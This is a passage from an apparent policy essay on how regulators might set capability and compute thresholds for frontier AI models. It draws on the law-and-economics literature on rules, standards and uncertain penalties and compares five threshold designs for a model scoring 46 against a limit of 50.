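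Scoring is also slow when developers release few models. If a developer reported 5% every time and the true probability was 15%, there would be about a 20% chance that none of ten models crossed the line. Scores can help decide whose ranges to trust, but preventing false ranges must depend mainly on audits.

### Rules, standards and uncertain penalties

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards. "Report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" is a rule, and "take reasonable care" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to do the research first, while a standard takes more work to use because everyone has to predict how a court will apply it.

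If researching a capability threshold cost $20 million, and arguing about each model under a standard cost $2 million, the rule would be cheaper after ten models. Rules clearly save money when they cover hundreds of developers. The saving is smaller at the frontier, where few companies release models and the research may soon need repeating.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A 95% upper bound calculated by a prescribed method is a detailed rule, because a developer can work out its duties before acting. "Significantly help" is a standard, even though it is two words. So a regulator can use a range and still set a clear rule.

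*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier AI, supervising companies closely and adding specific rules over time. It argues that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that early rules could become outdated or encourage box-ticking. It also accepts that some requirements could already be specific rules. A requirement to run a prescribed test and report the range seems a good candidate, even while the choice of safeguards remains a matter of judgement.

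Vague limits can make companies too careful or too careless. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model a company that doesn't know exactly where a court will set the limit. The chance of escaping liability for the harm it causes makes the company less careful. But extra care raises that chance, which makes it more careful. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the penalty.

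For example, suppose a developer gains 10 × ln(x) million dollars from allowing x million dollars of expected harm, so each extra million of harm benefits it less. The best level for society is $10 million of harm, where one more dollar of harm would benefit the developer by $1. If the limit were clearly $10 million and anyone over it had to pay for all the harm, the developer would choose $10 million.

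Now suppose the court could set the limit anywhere from $5 million to $15 million, with every value equally likely. The chance of liability is (x − 5)/10, so the developer maximises 10 ln(x) − x(x − 5)/10 and chooses about $8.4 million, which is too careful. If a violator has to pay only for the harm above the limit, the same uncertainty makes the developer too careless, and it chooses about $12.8 million.

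Charging violators two-thirds of the full harm would bring the developer back to the best level. A fixed fine of $10 million would not, because the developer would do better to allow $20 million of harm and pay the fine. Calfee and Craswell also find that companies that dislike risk are more likely to be too careful under full damages. But no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so developers have less reason to worry about the worst outcomes than the model assumes, and a regulator shouldn't count on a vague limit to make them cautious.

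The C/(C + L) rule doesn't determine how sure a court should be before it punishes somebody. In discussing the burden of proof, Kaplow contrasts medical treatment, which aims for the best result for the patient, with law, where a main aim is to influence how people behave beforehand. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the standard of proof in common-law countries may give people the strongest incentives to behave well, even if it doesn't minimise mistakes. Adding classifiers to a model is more like treating a patient, so a 16% exceedance probability can justify it. Fining the developer should instead depend on something it did or failed to do.

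### The case for a bright line

With an exact compute cutoff, developers can tell whether a rule will apply to them before they have a model to test. A company clearly below the cutoff can also comply cheaply, because it needs no statisticians or outside testers.

A bright line also helps competitors trust each other. The laboratory groups described earlier cooperated when they knew where the danger began, but mostly failed to when they didn't. In November, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss for such a limit but wants to work on shared measures. Both seem to recognise that companies will hold back more readily if they can see whether their rivals are doing the same.

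With a single-number threshold, the regulator has to establish only one fact in court, whereas if a duty depends on a range, the company's experts can challenge the sample of tasks, the correction for related tasks and the assumed shape of the errors. An exact number also protects officials from pressure, because a powerful company can more easily persuade a regulator that a disputed 6% is really 4% than that 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations are fewer than 10²⁵.

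Companies may accept a stricter limit in exchange for clarity. Regulators with limited resources often pursue the worst violations, which are easier to prove, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017). The paper it summarises, Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explains why this makes uncertainty expensive for companies. A company gets no reward for complying by a wide margin, but it pays more if its position is badly wrong. Large, well-advised companies therefore sometimes prefer a clear but less favourable rule. A regulator could use this preference to set a lower number, which would build in a safety margin without a statistical argument over each model.

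Some scholars place less value on legal certainty. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, shows that an uncertain limit can benefit society under some conditions, because it changes which companies find an action worthwhile. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, warns that calls for certainty are often about who gains from the rule. He also thinks steady, moderate uncertainty is probably better than large swings between certainty and uncertainty. This last point applies to compute thresholds, because a developer can't plan far ahead around an exact number that legislators may soon have to replace.

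These objections don't defeat the case for bright lines. The more serious problem is that compute may be the wrong thing to measure, as the 2026 Claude models below California's cutoff show. A court could establish beyond doubt how much compute was used to train them and still learn little about whether they were dangerous.

### Five designs for one model

The model that scored 46 with a standard error of 4 would be subject to different requirements under five designs that all use a threshold of 50.

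| Design | Result for the model | What the regulator must prove | How a developer could game it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cutoff: score above 50 | No duty | The score was above 50 | Stop improving its prompts at 49 | One score from a prescribed test |
| Cutoff with tolerance: score above 50, standard error at most 3 | Test again | The test was accurate enough and the score was above 50 | Understate the error | The score and the data behind its error |
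| Guard band: score above 43.4 | Safeguards | The score was above 43.4 | Lower the score by 2.6 points | The score and an earlier study of test error |
| Exceedance probability above 5% | Safeguards | The prescribed method gave more than 5% | Choose favourable assumptions | Test data, plus judgements about errors the test misses |
| Graduated bands: report above 1%, classifiers above 5%, delay above 75% | Report and classifiers | The prescribed method put the model in that band | Shade the estimate at the nearest boundary | The same, plus the cost and benefit of each duty |

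The exact cutoff is the cheapest, but the model counts as safe under it despite a 16% chance that it isn't. Based on the earlier cost figures, leaving out classifiers has an expected cost of about $9.5 million, compared with $3 million for adding them. Legislators could correct this by lowering the cutoff to 43, which would in effect make it a guard band.

A stated tolerance improves the measurement. To reduce the standard error from 4 to 3, the developer would need about 1.8 times as many independent tasks. But if the model then scored 46 again, the developer would have no duties, even though the probability that the model's true score exceeds the threshold would still be about 9%. This design suits mild duties, where missing a model isn't much worse than including a harmless one.

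A range also suits limits on compute, provided someone checks the records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) examine how to verify how AI companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. They think basic reporting would not hold up against companies trying to evade it during a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. A tolerance based on honest mistakes may therefore be too small once a limit gives companies a reason to cheat.

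With the guard band, the regulator does the statistics once. In this example, it takes 4 as the largest acceptable standard error and subtracts 1.645 × 4 from 50 to get 43.4. At that standard error, a model with a true score of 50 has a 5% chance of scoring below 43.4 and avoiding safeguards, and one with a true score of 45 has about a 66% chance of getting safeguards it doesn't need. The law should make 43.4 the legal limit, so that a developer can't defend a score of 46 by arguing that danger begins at 50. This design has the courtroom advantages of a bright line, but it can't adjust for evidence from outside the test.

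An exceedance probability can account for testers' beliefs about how much a test understates a model's ability. Suppose they believe that better prompting would add about 4 points to the model's score, with a standard deviation of 3. If this error is independent of the test error, the estimate rises from 46 to 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the exceedance probability rises from 16% to 50%. The guard band would still compare 46 with 43.4. However, the 4 points are a judgement, so a court could check only whether the regulator had followed the prescribed method, not whether the probability is really 50%. A rule based on exceedance probability needs a regulator with its own experts and a law that lets it act on their estimate.

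Under graduated bands, some disagreements don't change what a developer must do. If one expert says 10% and another says 40%, both estimates require a report and classifiers but no delay, so nobody has to resolve the dispute before acting. Developers would still dispute estimates near a boundary, especially the one at 75%, where a delay is at stake. The bands also take the most work to set up, because each duty needs its own estimate of benefits and drawbacks.

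A regulator could combine the designs. An exact compute cutoff could determine which developers have to register, run the prescribed tests and hand over the data, and the regulator could have the power to add smaller models that look dangerous. A guard band could trigger inexpensive safeguards, and the regulator could use probability bands to decide on costly ones such as a delay. It would then fine developers that skipped a test, hid a result or failed to add a safeguard on time. It could prove any of these violations without proving that the model was dangerous.
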